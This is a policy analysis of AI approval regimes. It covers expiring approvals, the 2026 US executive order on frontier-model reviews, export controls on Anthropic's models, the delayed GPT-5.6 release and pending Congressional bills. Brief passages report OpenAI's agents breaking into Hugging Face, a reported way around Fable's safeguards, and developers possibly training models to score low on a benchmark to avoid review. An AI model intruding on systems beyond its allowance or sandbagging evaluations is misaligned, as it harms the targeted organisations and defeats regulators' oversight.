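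The approval should also name a replacement for the system. A regulator can't easily switch off a hospital's chatbot if the hospital has dismissed the nurses who used to answer patients' questions. The last version that passed is often the cheapest replacement, so companies should have to keep it available.

Incident reports rarely include the cost of the replacement. deVadoss measures this cost in units of one failure. If the chatbot fails on 20% of questions and nurses fail on 1%, switching to nurses prevents 0.19 failures per question. The switch is worthwhile only if the nurses' pay and the harm to patients who have to wait add up to less than that. If the chatbot fails on 8% of questions, the total must be below 0.07.

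In the simulation with a 20% failure rate, withdrawing the system after the alarm reduced the average number of failures from 220 to 41. When each task handled by the replacement added a loss of 0.15, total losses fell from 220 to 182, but when it added 0.20, they rose to 229. A regulator that counted only failures would have seen the same improvement in both cases. It would always favour withdrawal if the replacement failed less often than the system. If it also ignored the replacement's failures, withdrawal would look better even when the replacement was worse.

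The regulator should still suspend dangerous systems. If one failure by the chatbot could kill a patient, preventing it matters far more than saving a few minutes of a nurse's time. The replacement's drawbacks matter more when the chatbot's failures are minor or the replacement is scarce. To judge those drawbacks, the regulator needs to know how many cases went to the replacement, how long people waited and how often the replacement failed.

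### Approvals that expire

An expiry date makes the company show that its product still deserves approval, whereas without one the regulator usually has to show that something has gone wrong before withdrawing it. The AI Act sets no expiry date for systems that companies assess themselves. A notified body's certificate, however, lasts at most four years for the listed high-risk uses and five years for AI in regulated products, and the body must reassess the system before extending it. deVadoss's complaint that approvals under the Act don't expire is therefore true only of self-assessed systems. Still, even four years is a long time for software that its maker updates every month. deVadoss would instead limit an approval to a stated number of uses.

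deVadoss points out that a standard American airworthiness certificate remains in force only while the aircraft is maintained according to the rules. An AI approval could similarly lapse if the company stopped monitoring its system or sending the results to the regulator. This condition would be easy to enforce, because an official would not have to wait for an accident to check whether the company had done the monitoring.

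Under accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious condition on early signs of benefit if the company then runs studies to confirm the benefit. If the studies fail, the agency can withdraw the approval, but this may take years. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011, and a confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in 2020, but the approval did not end until April 2023, after a hearing. Doctors could prescribe Makena throughout this dispute. In December 2022 Congress simplified the withdrawal procedure and let the FDA require companies to start confirmatory studies before approval.

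If Makena's approval had expired when the trial results were due, the company would have had to persuade the FDA to renew it, so delay would have hurt the company instead of helping it.

If approvals expire, a good product can lose its approval by failing a renewal test through bad luck. A system that fails 2% of the time has an 11% chance of failing each 400-trial test, so over four annual renewals it has about a 37% chance of losing its approval at least once. By each renewal, the agency should have a year of monitoring data, which it can combine with the new test results if the configuration hasn't changed. If a renewal application arrived on time and is still waiting in the agency's queue, the agency should let the approval continue unless monitoring has raised an alarm.

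## The United States review of frontier AI models in 2026

No American law requires a company to get permission before it releases an AI model, but in June 2026 the federal government forced one developer to withdraw two models and persuaded another to delay the general release of a third. The government has published very little about its reviews of AI models beyond an executive order. Much of what is known comes from the companies or from reporters' unnamed sources, and nobody outside the process can say whether automated test results determined any of these decisions.

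### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June, after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026), officials expected him to sign it on 21 May, but a debate within the administration about oversight and innovation delayed it. An earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days with certain models before the public could use them, but the final order shortened the period to 30 days.

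*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence agency, determines whether a model is covered after consulting other officials. In the same 60 days, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework that would let a developer ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who receive it early.

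Under the order, the 30-day period comes before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, so the public may wait longer than 30 days. News reports often describe it as a period before public release. A high benchmark score brings a model into the review, but the order sets no score or other standard that the model must meet to leave it.

The order states that it doesn't authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The President probably gave up little by including this limit. Just Security argues that he couldn't lawfully have created such a requirement without a supporting statute, and the order invokes none.

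### Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6

On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, says the department used an "is-informed letter", a notice to one company that it needs a licence for particular exports, but this is unconfirmed. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic said it couldn't enforce such a rule and had to shut the models down for everyone.

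Another private organisation had reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said it had already tested the model with government officials, who had assured it that the model was safe. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) states that the government's justification rested on verbal evidence, with no report of an expert-led evaluation. Londoño wrote it for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes vetting AI models, and drew on Anthropic's account. The government may have had classified evidence that it didn't share. But the new benchmark is unlikely to have led to the controls, since the agencies had until 1 August to build it and the controls came ten days into that period.

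At the end of June, Commerce lifted the controls but said it "reserves the right to reevaluate", according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). By then, lawmakers from both parties had demanded to know the controls' legal basis, and the legal technology firm Legion LegalTech had sued. Fable returned with new safeguards that send more requests to a weaker model.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. It said the government had asked for this limited release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default", although the company thought cooperation was the best route to wider access. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had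 approved a broad launch, which followed the next day. It is unknown what the government tested in those two weeks or whether any score affected the launch date.

### The framework and the Accord

CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete. White House staff went through it the next day with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Reports differ on how much the companies already knew. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that they had not yet seen details.

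The benchmark and its thresholds are classified. The framework isn't, but the White House had no plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). It is unconfirmed whether the White House has published it since.

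People briefed on the framework described some of its contents to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the review, the government has to store a model in a high-security environment and log who uses it. The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and run, even though a false approval is hardest to reverse for these models. The government would also find it hard to control them once they were public.

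On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a separate agreement, the White House Accord, which is also voluntary. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies set dates for carrying it out when they met officials on 3 December. By the end of 2026, each company should form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. By the end of January 2027, each should have minimum standards for its internal controls, and an independent committee of its board should aim to have met to review compliance.

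An external auditor could find problems that a 30-day government review misses, particularly if the auditor keeps working after the model's release. But companies that hire their own auditors recreate the arrangement that produced so many false reports in Gujarat. The December milestones also concern the companies' controls in general, so an auditor could be satisfied with those controls without judging any particular model.

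### Applying the steps of an approval

The table separates what the order establishes from what companies, commentators and reporters have described.

| Step | Documented in the order | Reported | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No specific AI statute; no mandatory licence | Commerce used export controls | Whether a court would uphold that use |
| Stated standard | A classified threshold for covered models | No clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or national security risk | What makes a model safe enough to release |
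| Validity of the test | The benchmark measures cyber capabilities | Officials want models close to their release version | The tasks, set-up and error rates |
| Independence | Government agencies develop the benchmark | Companies discuss the results and release privately with officials | Whether anyone outside the executive branch has checked the benchmark |
| Audit access | Agencies share assessments "as appropriate" | Logs record who uses a model | Whether anyone keeps the full outputs and marks |
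| Named decision-maker | The NSA Director determines which models are covered | Officials from several bodies take part in the review | Who decided when GPT-5.6 could go on general release |
| Reasons | No duty to give any | Commerce relied on verbal evidence about Fable | Whether either company received detailed written reasons |
| Appeal | No enforceable rights | Anthropic negotiated privately; Legion LegalTech sued | What happened to the lawsuit |
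| Renewal | No expiry date or rule on updates | Commerce may reconsider Fable and Mythos | What would make it do so |

The test covers only cyber capability, which is a serious weakness even if the benchmark is excellent. A model that can't break into a computer network might still help someone make a nerve agent, but under the order its cyber score alone would keep it out of the framework. The choice of set-up could also put the same model above or below the threshold, as the two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra would have done. Officials were sensible to ask for models close to release, because that reduces the risk of testing one configuration and releasing another, but it also leaves the developer little time to fix any problems officials find.

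The NSA doesn't depend on AI companies for income, but it may want to use the abilities it is assessing as dangers, because part of its work is breaking into foreign computer systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum signed three days after the order directs national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. This doesn't show that the NSA would distort a test, but it is a reason for someone else to check whether the agency is more lenient with models it wants to use.

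The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is the obvious candidate but is poorly placed to do the job. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two unnamed former officials said officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters think this could bring the centre more money and influence, while critics worry that officials could soften its findings to suit the industry.

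A developer that disagrees with a determination has few options. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, notes that the order sets no deadlines for the government to respond and that the classified record gives developers little basis for a challenge. Export controls may be even harder to challenge. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the usual basis for such controls, exempts export control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on reasons and judicial review. A company could still claim that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but a court hearing that claim couldn't examine the quality of the evidence about Fable.

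### The case for secrecy and speed

The White House declined to comment when Axios asked about its plan to keep the framework private, so part of the case for secrecy has to be inferred. Publishing the benchmark's tasks could tell foreign governments which attacks worry the NSA. It could also help developers train their models to get the score they want, including a low score to avoid the review. A published threshold might also reveal how much hacking ability American networks can withstand.

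The case for speed is stronger. If someone finds a way around the safeguards of a model that can attack hospitals, a government that needs six months to write a rule will act too late. The danger was more than hypothetical, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, in July. The order also aims to get capable models quickly to the people who repair software, and a long review would delay them as well as attackers.

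Neither argument justifies keeping the whole framework private. A developer needs to know who reviews its model, how long the review takes and what it can do if it disagrees with the decision, and those facts wouldn't help an attacker. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests classified while publishing a rough measure of computing power or capability, so that developers can tell whether the review applies to them. The government can also act in an emergency and give its reasons later. Commerce could have suspended Fable for 14 days on verbal evidence, tested the reported weakness in that time and then published a summary.

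Keeping the framework secret also affects competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the White House to publish it, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. A large company that attended the preview can plan its release around the review, while a start-up that wasn't invited may have to guess whether the review covers it.

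### Whether the review is a licence in practice

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The progressive think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It mainly objects that a president can now decide in secret who gets a model early and when a company may release it. An administration could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release a similar one.

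The review wasn't legally an approval, except during the roughly two and a half weeks of export controls. OpenAI could apparently have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June without breaking any law. But two weeks earlier it had seen Anthropic lose access to its own market, so it had good reason to think that refusing the government's request would be expensive. A request from a government that can impose export controls within days can have much the same effect as a licence condition.

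The Center for American Progress is more certain about why OpenAI agreed than the evidence allows. OpenAI may have feared export controls, wanted the government as a customer, or shared the government's concern about hacking. OpenAI's statement is consistent with all three motives.

Londoño reaches a similar conclusion from the other side of politics. He considers drug-style approval deeply flawed but thinks the current system may be worse, because an established agency must at least give public reasons and allow appeals. He also claims that companies that don't submit to the tests will probably face retaliation. The Fable case is weak evidence for that claim because Anthropic says it had cooperated with government testing. The case better supports the worry that cooperation gives a company no assurance about what happens next.

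### The American AI Security Act

A statute could provide much of what the informal process lacks. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, announced the American AI Security Act on 18 September and introduced it with Representative Mike Lawler, a Republican, on 10 November. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* gives the fullest account of the bill. The Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the NSA, the Defense Department and others. Before releasing a covered model or deploying it after a substantial modification, a developer would have to give the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans.

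The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days for the review, extendable once by another 30. The developer could then generally deploy the model only if it carried out the NSA's recommendations. "This isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation," Gottheimer said, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

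The bill would make the review mandatory, extend it beyond hacking and give it a legal basis. It would also give a lot of work to the NSA, whose expertise is in codes and networks. If five developers each submitted six new or substantially modified models a year, the agency would receive 30. At 30 days each, it would have two or three reviews open at any time, or about five if it always extended them to 60 days. Sixty days would probably be enough to question a model extensively and try to break its safeguards, but it would be short for the Level 2 audit described earlier, which takes months.

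Gottheimer objects to relying on outside testers because, he says, they lack the capacity and the security clearances. That is a good reason to keep the classified work in government. Outside testers could still do the rest, which would give the NSA's specialists more time for the questions only they can answer.

### Approval by default

If the government did not finish the review in time, the bill would let the developer deploy the model anyway. This rule would protect companies from an agency that never answers. After June 2026, an AI company could reasonably fear an unexplained delay more than a refusal, because it could at least argue against a refusal. The rule would also give Congress a reason to pay for enough reviewers.

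Approval by default means that bad products can get through when the agency is slow. The FDA's missing its target date doesn't make a drug legal to sell. When nothing may be released without an answer, delay keeps good products from the public instead.

Suppose the NSA's reviewers need 20 days for each model and can study only one at a time. If five companies submit models in the same week, the reviewers can finish three in 60 days, and the other two models can go on the market without a completed review. The reviewers may also spend longest on the most capable and unusual models, so the models whose reviews are unfinished could be those that most needed a decision.

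When a model is approved because a deadline has passed, nobody is accountable for the approval in the usual way. A statute can make the approval legally valid, which avoids the problem in the Australian tax case, but no official has weighed the evidence, signed a decision or given reasons. If the model later causes a disaster, Congress can ask why the NSA was late, and will probably hear about staff shortages, but there may be no official who thought the model was safe and can explain why. An official who expects blame whether she approves or refuses might prefer to let the deadline pass.

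Developers could exploit the deadline too, by submitting an incomplete file and answering questions slowly. The clock should start only when the file is complete, and pause while the developer prepares an answer. The agency would need to list the required documents in advance. Otherwise it could delay the deadline indefinitely by requesting more documents.

A better rule would send an unfinished review on the sixtieth day to a named senior official, who would have five days to allow, limit or refuse the release and give written reasons. If she didn't decide in time, a court could order her to. The company would still get a quick answer, and the official would be responsible for it. If Congress wants to keep approval by default, it could limit it to closed models that have shown no dangerous abilities in a first round of tests, because a company can switch off a closed model if the finished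 review finds it unsafe.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for more federal oversight, but their proposals differ. Lau and colleagues reported that after the June order, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for mandatory third-party testing, and he wants the government to be able to block models that fail. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the federal testing centre more money and support, and Reuters reported in September that the company was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. OpenAI could therefore support government testing and still object to the process for GPT-5.6, because it didn't want a release to depend indefinitely on informal requests.

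In September, Amodei also proposed that leading developers give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including desks, badges and company laptops. Anthropic said it would do this on its own, and Altman quickly made the same commitment for OpenAI. Such evaluators could hear about an unfavourable test informally, as an FAA engineer at Boeing might have done. But a company can withdraw access that it gave voluntarily. Unless a law protected the evaluators' access and let them report to the regulator without the company's permission, they would be less independent than their position suggests.

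These proposals also suit the companies that made them. A large developer can afford permanent evaluators and frequent tests more easily than a small competitor, and it would benefit from replacing unpredictable interventions with a fixed procedure. The public would also benefit from a fixed procedure, so the companies' interest is no reason to reject the proposals. Congress could limit the burden on smaller companies by making the rules depend on what a model can do.

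The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, takes roughly that approach. It would require developers of the most capable systems to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The bill would also override many state rules on how companies build models, including some of the audit laws discussed earlier. Its outside reviewers could complement the NSA by examining how a company manages its risks, while the NSA tests individual models for dangerous abilities.

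Neither bill had become law by early December. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, and Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author had not yet agreed to the changes. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. Until Congress passes something, the next developer with a model like Mythos will face an unpublished framework, a classified threshold and the possibility of export controls.
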